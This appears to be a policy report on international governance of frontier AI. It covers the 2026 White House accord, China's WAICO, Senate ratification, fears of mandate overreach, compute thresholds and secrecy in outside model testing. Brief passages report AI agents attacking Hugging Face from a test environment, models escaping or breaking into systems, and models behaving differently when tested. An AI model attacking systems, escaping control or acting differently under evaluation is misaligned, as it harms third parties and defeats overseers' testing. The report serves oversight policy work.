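The main national substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of control (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

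These steps resemble parts of what the September signatories asked for, including outside evaluation, but the companies control them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor appointed by government and no single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and good practice among themselves. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as "self-policing". The law firm contrasts it with his June order for a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release.

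On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The force is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that the force is meant to keep the United States in the lead in AI, and that Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high". The force may study safety, but with that purpose it is not an independent regulator.

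These substitutes fit the American argument poorly. Congress did not vote on the accord, and unelected company employees will write the detailed standards. Kratsios said in Delhi that the administration wants to help legislators create a national framework, but the aims he listed were to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers and communities, with no mention of dangerous capabilities of frontier models. An elected president and Congress are entitled to leave the matter to companies, but then Americans face a choice between international oversight and self-regulation, and an appeal to elected lawmakers does little to settle it.

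### China's position

China's official documents combine support for international bodies with strict limits on what those bodies may do. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backs discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls on AI providers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN in September 2025 that China supports a central role for the UN, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

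China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization follows the same pattern. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, officials called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and the new body a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system, despite China's stated preference for the UN.

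Under WAICO's founding agreement, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Any state may join. The agreement commits the organisation to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". A 2025 commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN went further, placing non-interference at the core of WAICO's mission, along with training and infrastructure for poorer countries. This is a commentator's reading, not a rule of the organisation, but it is consistent with the official language. Such a body can lend experts and hold meetings, but it could hardly send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory unless China agreed to each visit.

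The principle of non-interference may help explain why China did not sign the September appeal. The appeal's call for a UN institution matches what Beijing proposed in 2023, but its requests for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and verification fit badly with that principle. Timing may also have played a part, since China had founded its own organisation two months earlier and Xi was due at the White House three days later. China's absence alone is weak evidence that it objected to the appeal, since several of America's allies had not signed either.

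The United States publicly rejects global governance of AI and China promotes it, but their positions on foreign authority over their own developers are much closer. The United States refuses to join a body that might acquire such authority, and China supports bodies whose principles rule it out.

### States that would gain control

A strong international body might give a country without a frontier developer more control over AI. The country's parliament can ban the sale of a model at home, but it cannot make a company in California or Hangzhou reveal what the model did in testing, or stop an agent that escapes there from reaching computers elsewhere. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the broader argument in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that most states can now achieve their aims only as members in good standing of international arrangements, so a state left outside is less sovereign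 in practice.

Leaders made versions of this case at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. President Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses without depending on "a handful of private actors" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said in Delhi that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (Telegraph India).

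These governments would give up less than the United States or China, because they have few frontier laboratories to inspect. Their willingness to sign is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had a leading company of their own. Some also have no strong preference about who gives them a say. Kazakhstan is a founding member of China's organisation, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the country's leader among the signatories of the September appeal.

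Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has tried to make an international AI body easier for Washington to accept. He told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's name, according to Enikos' *AI*. This could help with a government that dislikes the UN in particular, but not with one that objects to any outside authority.

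### Testing the American argument

Elected representatives can make rules by treaty as well as by statute. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship Wimbledon through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1923 that the treaty restricted how Germany could use its sovereign rights, but that the power to make such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. The precedent is awkward because Germany had signed the treaty under duress, but lawyers still rely on the principle. If Congress approved an AI treaty, Americans' own representatives would have made its rules.

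This reply works better for precise obligations than for delegation. Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), pointed out that a state can use its legal right to sign treaties in a way that lets outsiders influence its domestic decisions. Senators who approve a fixed list of tests know what they are accepting, but if they approve an agency that writes the tests later, they have consented to the agency and not to each test. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring members to ratify every important change, but the rules may then lag years behind the technology.

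The claim that an international body would not answer to voters has serious academic support. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are not democratic and are unlikely to become so, because the chain of delegation from citizens to officials is too long for ordinary people to follow or control. US regulators are also unelected, but Congress can change their mandates by ordinary law, whereas changing an international body's mandate requires other governments' agreement.

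Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik, however, argued in 2009 that international institutions can strengthen democracy at home, for instance by limiting the influence of special interests and improving the information available to the public. Legislators now learn much of what they know about unreleased AI models from the companies that built them, and an international testing body could give them an outside report to compare with the companies' accounts. Such a body would make no decisions on Americans' behalf, so Dahl's objection applies much less to it than to a licensing authority.

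Governments can combine obligation, precision and delegation in many ways. A treaty to report accidents, for example, would be legally binding without giving any foreign official authority. Kratsios leaves out such arrangements when he describes international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. Existing UN work on AI is even less intrusive than such a treaty would be. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told NBC News in 2025 that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions".

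The weakest assumption in the sovereignty objection is that national rules are enough. National control makes sense for questions on which societies reasonably differ, such as how schools or courts should use AI, but the case for it is much weaker when a model can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers in another country. The people at risk there have no vote in the country that regulates the developer, so the argument for accountable government also supports giving them a say.

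From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. American lawmakers had no power over the Canadian plant, but the two governments agreed to set up a tribunal. In 1941 it ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it prescribed how the smelter had to operate. An international body thus protected American farmers by restricting a foreign company. The parallel with AI is limited, because everyone knew where the fumes came from, while investigators may struggle to trace an AI-assisted attack. The tribunal also dealt with only one plant and then disbanded. Harm across borders requires governments to cooperate, but they can sometimes do so without a permanent organisation.

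A withdrawal clause would limit the remaining loss of sovereignty. A country may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, although the organisation's constitution contains no such right. The Trump administration used that reservation to withdraw the country in January 2026.

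A state that leaves an oversight body cannot take back what inspectors have learned, and it may face trade penalties. Easy exit makes membership less valuable to the other members. If a state needs six months to train a dangerous new model and can leave on three months' notice, it can prepare in secret, announce its departure and finish before the others have time to respond. A longer notice period gives them more security but leaves each member less free.

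The plan for an International AI Organization, which would certify countries and leave companies under national law, comes closest to meeting the American objection. The United States could still decide how to regulate, but it would have to impose binding rules on frontier developers or accept exclusion from trade with certified countries. The plan should therefore be tolerable to a government that cares mainly about who writes the rules, but not to one that does not want the rules. At the Security Council, Kratsios also said that there was no reason to "constrain" superintelligence with new global structures, and Trump told the General Assembly that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in". Both remarks suggest that a better-designed body would remove only part of the resistance.

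### Ratification in the United States

Even a US president who wanted a treaty could make one only if two thirds of the senators present consented, as Article II of the Constitution requires. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty needs support from both. Because every state has two senators, the 34 could come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7% of the country's people.

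Opponents can defeat a treaty on grounds of sovereignty even when it gives an international body very little power. In December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of the required two thirds. The convention drew heavily on American disability law, and its expert committee can only make recommendations. Opponents still warned that it would let UN officials interfere with how parents educate their children. They would have a much stronger sovereignty argument against an AI treaty with inspectors.

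The president has other ways of making international agreements:

| Route | Who must approve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of senators present | A third of the Senate plus one vote can block it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | It generally cannot impose new duties on companies |
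| Political commitment | The president | It has no legal force |

The congressional-executive agreement is the most realistic route to a body with real powers. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization this way. Some constitutional lawyers think the most important commitments still require a treaty, and supporters of an AI body can expect that argument in court and in the Senate. If the agreement also limited military AI, it might fall under a federal arms control statute that forbids the executive from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress.

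Most treaties that regulate private conduct also need an ordinary law to take effect at home. Congress would have to require data centre owners to admit inspectors and provide for search warrants, since the Constitution protects private premises from unreasonable searches. It passed a similar law in 1998 for inspections of chemical plants. A president acting alone could agree to exchange test results or warnings with another government, as long as existing law gave American agencies the information.

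China also has to consider how the United States joins and leaves treaties. American presidents signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the United States ratified neither. It joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A Chinese leader who expects the next president to abandon an AI agreement has less reason to open laboratories under this one, even if both governments want the agreement to work. The drafters could delay the treaty's entry into force until both countries have ratified it, so that China would not be bound before the United States, but that would not protect China against a later American withdrawal.

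## Fear that the body will exceed its mandate

A government may be willing to give an international body one narrow power but still refuse to sign because it doubts the power will stay narrow. Overreach is the use or growth of a body's powers beyond the purpose for which its members granted them. A state gives up some sovereignty when it joins, and that loss continues even if the body keeps to its task. Overreach, however, may never happen, so each government has to guess how likely it is.

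Suppose joining a testing body would give a state safety benefits worth 5 and take away freedom worth 3, so the state should join. If the state sees a chance q that the body will grow until the lost freedom is worth 12, the expected loss is 3 + 9q, which exceeds 5 once q is above about 22%. A right to withdraw only partly solves this. If leaving would mean a loss of 4, for instance from trade penalties, joining would be worthwhile for q up to one third. But the state would then remain a member until the lost freedom reached 9, and a body that grew in small steps might stay below that level for years.

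### How a mandate grows

Political scientists explain the growth of mandates with principal-agent theory, which economists first developed to study relationships such as the one between shareholders and managers. A principal hands a task to an agent who has more time or skill for it, then struggles to make sure the agent does what the principal wanted. In an international body, the member states are the principals and the staff are the agent.

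The body's staff would soon know more than its member governments. Inspectors would study unreleased models that most governments never see, and if they reported that a new danger called for wider access, few members could check the claim. Even honest inspectors might seek to expand their role. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that international organisations often expand because their experts sincerely regard new problems as part of the job. For example, staff who test whether models can help make biological weapons might notice that some models behave differently when tested, and then ask for companies' training records to find out why.

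A body also has to interpret its own mandate. The World Trade Organization's rules forbid its judges to add to members' obligations or diminish their rights. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of breaking this rule and blocked the appointment of new judges. In December 2019, the body was left with too few judges to hear an appeal. Other members disputed the accusation. The rule could not settle the dispute because someone still had to decide what counted as adding an obligation.

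Members can overrule the staff only if enough of them agree. In a simple example, five states want tests set at strictness levels 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The founders settle on 5, and the staff later move the level. Each state then votes for whichever of the two levels is closer to its own preference.

| Votes needed to overrule the staff | Levels that no vote can change |
|---|---|
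| 3 of 5 | 5 only |
| 4 of 5 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 to 9 |

Under a unanimity rule, the staff could raise the level from 5 to 9, and the state that wants 9 would block any attempt to lower it. If all five states wanted 5, the staff could not keep the level elsewhere for long under any of these rules. Wary governments often insist on unanimity, which stops other members from imposing new duties on them but also lets a single state prevent the others from reversing a staff decision.

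The theory explains how bodies can grow, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Members control budgets and appointments, and many organisations decline. In 2018, the political scientist Julia Gray reviewed international economic organisations and classed about 38% of them as "zombies", which still operate but make little progress towards their goals.

### The refused G7 testing group

France holds the 2026 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States. In the G7 ministerial declaration (2026) of 29 May, the members' technology ministers promised discussions to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". They did not mention joint tests or a new group.

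After the summer's hacking incidents, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at ministerial meetings in September and October to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which summarises a Politico Europe report. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a similar idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) reported that he described a "technology stability council" that would assess models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested copying the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations.

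The ministers met online on 20 October, and France published a statement as G7 president. The fullest account is by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. France called for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents, and preferred to build on existing work, including that of the international network of testing institutes. It offered a high-level group only as an option. The group would link four existing G7 channels, for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial regulators' cyber defences and diplomacy, especially when a serious AI development affected several of them at once.

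The G7 ministers' meeting did not produce a joint statement. France's document was a summary by the presidency, which the other members had not approved. Early coverage made the meeting sound more successful. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods of assessing risk. On 4 November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the attempt at a joint statement had failed. She said the United States was not ready to issue one with the other six and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She proposed resuming the talks in December.

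A White House official told Politico Europe anonymously that the French proposal was vaguely defined and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force. According to the Greek site topontiki.gr, he credited it with bringing government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

The complaint about vagueness had some basis. Within a month, ministers had described both a council that would assess products before release and a committee that would connect four working groups, and the council would have far more power. But the October version was the mildest, and Washington would not endorse even that in a joint statement.

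The complaint about bureaucracy is harder to assess, because a working group of officials has no staff of its own to pursue a wider mandate. Such groups do sometimes grow into organisations. Carney's model, the Financial Stability Board, began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 created in 1999. It became the Board ten years later, with more members and a broader mandate. But governments chose that expansion after the financial crisis, and the Board still cannot impose legal duties on anyone.

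Other American decisions help show how much the group's scope mattered. In mid-October G7 finance leaders approved a narrow task, exercises in which officials rehearse their response to cyberattacks that use frontier AI, according to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. In June a State Department official had opposed global standards but seen value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

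But Washington also cares about who is in charge. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump, his officials and the heads of AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards that same month. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that by early September the White House had finished an unpublished framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment, while urging other countries to hold off on regulation. So the administration did not object to pre-release testing as such.

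Its dispute with Britain over early access to models supports the same conclusion. A senior official said the United States wanted to examine new models and secure American systems before companies shared them with allies, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A G7 group that tested models on equal terms would have ended that priority, even if France had drafted its mandate narrowly. Fear of overreach may well have contributed to the refusal, but wanting to test first and lead the effort probably mattered at least as much.

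The discussion continued after the refusal. On 9 November, ministers from the G7 and invited countries discussed frontier AI and international security in Paris, according to Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI*.

### Meta and the European code

Companies fear overreach too. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

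The Commission replied that companies which did not sign the code would have to prove by other means that they obeyed the Act, and might face closer scrutiny. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, so Meta avoided the code's particular methods but gave up the easier way to show compliance.

Kaplan's claim is partly right. For the riskiest models, the Act's articles require evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they do not require outside testers. Under the code, developers also bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. However, the Act's preamble mentions external testing as one possibility, and legislators expected a code to fill in the details. The experts therefore stayed within their mandate, although the Commission's reply shows how a voluntary text can become hard to refuse.

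OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Its choice suggests that companies would resist an international body less if it kept safety separate from other disputes.

Commercial interest may explain some of these positions. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that companies act strategically when governments compete over AI rules, and sometimes try to capture the rules. A company that dislikes a duty has reason to say that the regulator had no right to impose it. Some large firms are accused of the opposite, welcoming rules that keep out smaller rivals. An outsider can still test a claim of overreach by comparing the duty with the law, as with the external evaluators.

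### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold becomes outdated, even though it seems to leave a body little to interpret, since a training run is either above it or below it. In a hypothetical example, a treaty requires a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size costs $100 million when the treaty takes effect. A dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help, at first takes ten times as much compute. Every year, better methods cut the compute needed for that skill by two thirds, and the price of each operation falls by 30%.

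| Years after the start | Compute needed for the dangerous skill | Cost of a model with that skill | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | $233 million | $70 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $54 million | $49 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | $13 million | $34 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $3 million | $24 million |

At the start, the rule requires a licence for every model trained with between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, although none of them has the dangerous skill. Soon after the second year, the rule begins to miss dangerous models. By the fourth year, a developer could build a dangerous model for $3 million, using about an eighth of the compute that would trigger the rule.

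As prices fall, more harmless models also cross the threshold. Suppose five developers can afford a training run at the threshold now and 50 can in three years, with 40 of the newcomers building models for weather forecasts or film effects. Officials then have 40 more harmless applications to read, while the developer of the $13 million model that can break into networks doesn't have to submit it.

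The assumed pace is realistic. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a fall of roughly 65% a year.

Keeping up with the danger in this example would mean cutting the threshold to about 10²⁵ operations by the fourth year. Runs of that size would then cost $2.4 million, so the licensing rules would reach many small companies and some universities. A government that had agreed to license a few giant laboratories could call this overreach, even though the body was still pursuing its original purpose. Exempting the weather models would also take judgment, and whoever decided could favour some developers over others.

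Lawmakers have already had to decide who holds this power. Under the AI Act, the Commission may change the European threshold of 10²⁵, extend the rules to a model below it, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it poses no systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a state department advise yearly on its definitions but leaves changes to the legislature. This gives officials less power, but updates then depend on how quickly the legislature acts.

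### The complaint that these initiatives are too weak

Some campaigners worry that international initiatives will do too little. CeSIA, which helped organise the 2025 appeal for red lines, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The Call sets no red lines. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Élysée's announcement also included no timetable or system of sanctions.

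Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments are losing control of companies, and that they are wrong to frame the problem as losing control of a technology. He told cash.ch that irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. His approach would not require a new international body that could exceed its mandate.

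He has a point about speed. If the compute needed for a dangerous skill falls by two thirds a year, a threshold governments choose at the start of a four-year negotiation will be 81 times too high by the end. But criminal law also has limits. Laws against hacking usually require intent or knowledge, which prosecutors may struggle to prove when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. And a country can punish a foreign company only if its courts can reach the company's staff or assets.

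A vague text can disappoint both critics of weak agreements and those who fear overreach, because it obliges nobody to act now but leaves room for the body to claim wider powers later.

### Remedies and their price

One remedy is a closed list, which limits a body to the powers named in its treaty. This would have addressed the White House's complaint about vague scope, but it makes the body slow to adapt. If an amendment takes three years, the threshold in the worked example drifts by a factor of 27 in that time.

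Drafters could instead write a yearly reduction into the treaty, leaving officials no discretion. But a threshold that falls by two thirds a year would be wrong if progress were faster or slower than that. If the compute needed for the skill only halved each year, the threshold would be five times too low after four years and would catch many harmless models. If the compute needed fell by four fifths each year, the threshold would be nearly eight times too high by then. A better compromise is to let the body move the threshold within a fixed band. In the example, a band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ would last a little over four years before members had to agree on a new one.

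Sunset clauses end a mandate on a set date unless members renew it, so a body can't continue just because members fail to agree on closing it. They also let a member punish findings it dislikes by blocking renewal. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team with renewable one-year mandates to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed renewal in late 2017, and the team closed.

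The following year, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff assign blame for attacks in Syria. Russia protested that the chemical weapons treaty gave them no such power. A single veto had ended a useful investigation, and a majority then approved what the losing side considered overreach. A government that expects to be in the minority on AI therefore has good reason to want a veto.

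How much damage a veto does depends on what it covers. If a state could veto an inspection of its own laboratories, the inspectors would see only what it wanted them to see. A veto over new powers does less damage, because the body can keep using the powers it already has. The AI Act gives a similar veto to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Either can block a change to the compute threshold by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to make such changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. A six-month delay is tolerable, although at the pace in the example the compute needed for the dangerous skill would fall by about 42% in that time.

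The chemical weapons treaty protects members against abusive inspections without giving any one of them a veto. A member may demand a short-notice inspection of another member. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No state used the procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis.

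When the G7 talks resume, France could offer a group that only exchanges incident reports, expires after two years and gains new tasks only if every member agrees. This would give up model testing, the most valuable part of the original plan. But it would answer most objections about scope or bureaucracy, and a second American refusal would suggest that Washington mainly wants to keep control.

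## Secrecy and outside testing of models

Even an international body that stayed within its mandate would learn secrets, because testing a frontier model well requires information that the developer hides from competitors and that the developer's government may want to hide from other states. Arms inspectors face a similar problem, and political scientists have worked out when it makes an agreement impossible.

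### When inspectors learn too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse weapons inspections because of what else the inspectors would see. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack the base. States therefore forgo a way to calm each other's fears of secret cheating. Those fears are the usual explanation for why states keep arming when agreed limits would leave both sides better off.

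An agreement therefore has to give inspectors enough access to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

Suppose inspectors' access runs from 0 to 100% and equals the chance of catching a violation. A state that cheats gains 4 if it escapes notice and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. At access level a, its average gain is 4(1 − a) − 6a, or 4 − 10a, so cheating brings an average loss once access exceeds 40%. The inspecting state gets 3 from keeping the agreement and 5a from breaking it to use what its inspectors have learned, so it keeps the agreement as long as access is no higher than 60%. Neither state has a reason to break the agreement when access is between 40% and 60%.

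Now suppose inspections reveal twice as much, and breaking the agreement is worth 10a. The safe limit on access falls to 30%, below the 40% needed to deter cheating, so no level of access works. Shielding half of what inspectors would learn would bring the limit back to 60%. Better tests would also help. If inspectors caught violations twice as often at any given level of access, 20% would be enough to deter cheating, and any level from 20% to 30% would work.

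Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check compliance without inspectors. The arms races in the study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the arming this problem caused.

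Technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better tools for observing compliance can also make espionage more effective.

Inspections are more likely to expose secrets when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors then have to look more closely. The risk also grows when other secrets are kept near what they are inspecting. AI models need close inspection because a company can copy one quickly and the same model may repair software or attack it. A civilian company in an open society should have fewer other secrets nearby than a weapons factory, which makes it easier to inspect, though less so if it also works for the armed forces.

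Some agreements need no inspectors because each side can monitor the other on its own. The closest equivalent in AI is testing models after release. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so American officials can test those models without permission. The weights of the leading American models are not public, so Chinese testers can only query the released versions. Neither government can use this method to check the other's models before release, when they can already cause harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test environment.

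### What testers need to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them fully examine and alter its internal calculations. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

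| What testers receive | What it helps them find out | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | What an ordinary user could make it do | Unreleased abilities and release plans |
| A version without safeguards | What it can do when it does not refuse | Direct help with an attack, if someone misuses or steals it |
| Its written reasoning | Whether it failed a task or declined it | Hazardous details, and material for competitors to imitate |
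| Internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise estimates from fewer trials | Clues to its size and design |
| Training records | Which dangerous subjects it may have learned | Trade secrets about data and methods |
| The weights | Abilities and behaviour that queries miss | The whole product, including any military use |

Testers can get most of the benefit of the last row without taking the weights away. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection or at its offices.

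Shallow access mainly causes false reassurance. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester with only the public version may not know whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer. Short tests have the same effect. The European code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

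Advocates of wider access think that companies can control the risks with confidentiality agreements, staff vetting, temporary accounts and records of everything a tester does. They add that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside tests that no law requires. But those voluntary tests only show that companies can tolerate the access they already give, which is mostly shallow. Several of the proposed safeguards also depend on the tester fearing a lawsuit or the loss of future contracts, which would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

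Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of companies' AI systems, argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. Running a test on the developer's servers protects the model but can reveal the questions. The developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would measure memory instead of ability. Government weapons experts may also be unwilling to show a company exactly what worries them.

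### How national institutes get access

In the United States, the government's access to models for testing depends on agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing institute, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These build on earlier agreements, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes as voluntary.

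By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The companies have therefore accepted some of the riskier kinds of access in the table, at least when their own government does the testing.

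Britain's institute also depends on developers' consent. Eight major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let it check models before release, but the institute then had trouble getting access, The Logic reported. Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

The EU has a firmer legal basis for outside testing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Act also requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets. This combination of compulsory access and a legal duty of secrecy is the nearest existing precedent for an international testing body, but the Act does not cover AI built solely for military or national security purposes.

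An institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate has a strong reason not to share what it learns. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information if an institute mishandles their secrets or shares them too widely. Foreign partners would benefit from a shared result, but they cannot replace the access the institute might lose by sharing it.

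### Why allies withhold results

Test findings about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous even if the developer never releases the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI institute wrote for the country's innovation department (ISED), explains that such tests may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or breaking into computers. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would also help an attacker do the same. Developers can repair a model on their own servers, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

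Even a short summary of test results carries risks. If an institute reports that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, thieves learn that the model is worth stealing. Rivals also learn that the developer's line of research works, which may be more valuable to know.

Wider sharing increases these risks. The international network of testing institutes has ten members. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% if two members held the secret and about 18% if all ten did. The least secure member could also account for most of the risk, which gives the others a reason to exclude it.

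Thurnherr sorts information by these risks and argues that Britain and the United States should freely share testing standards, software and definitions of incidents. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, and results once a model is public. For now, they should keep pre-release results and model access out of the network, though they might share them with a trusted ally. Canada's institute is somewhat more open to sharing, and suggests that evaluators could securely send network members even methods for defeating safeguards, while keeping them from the public.

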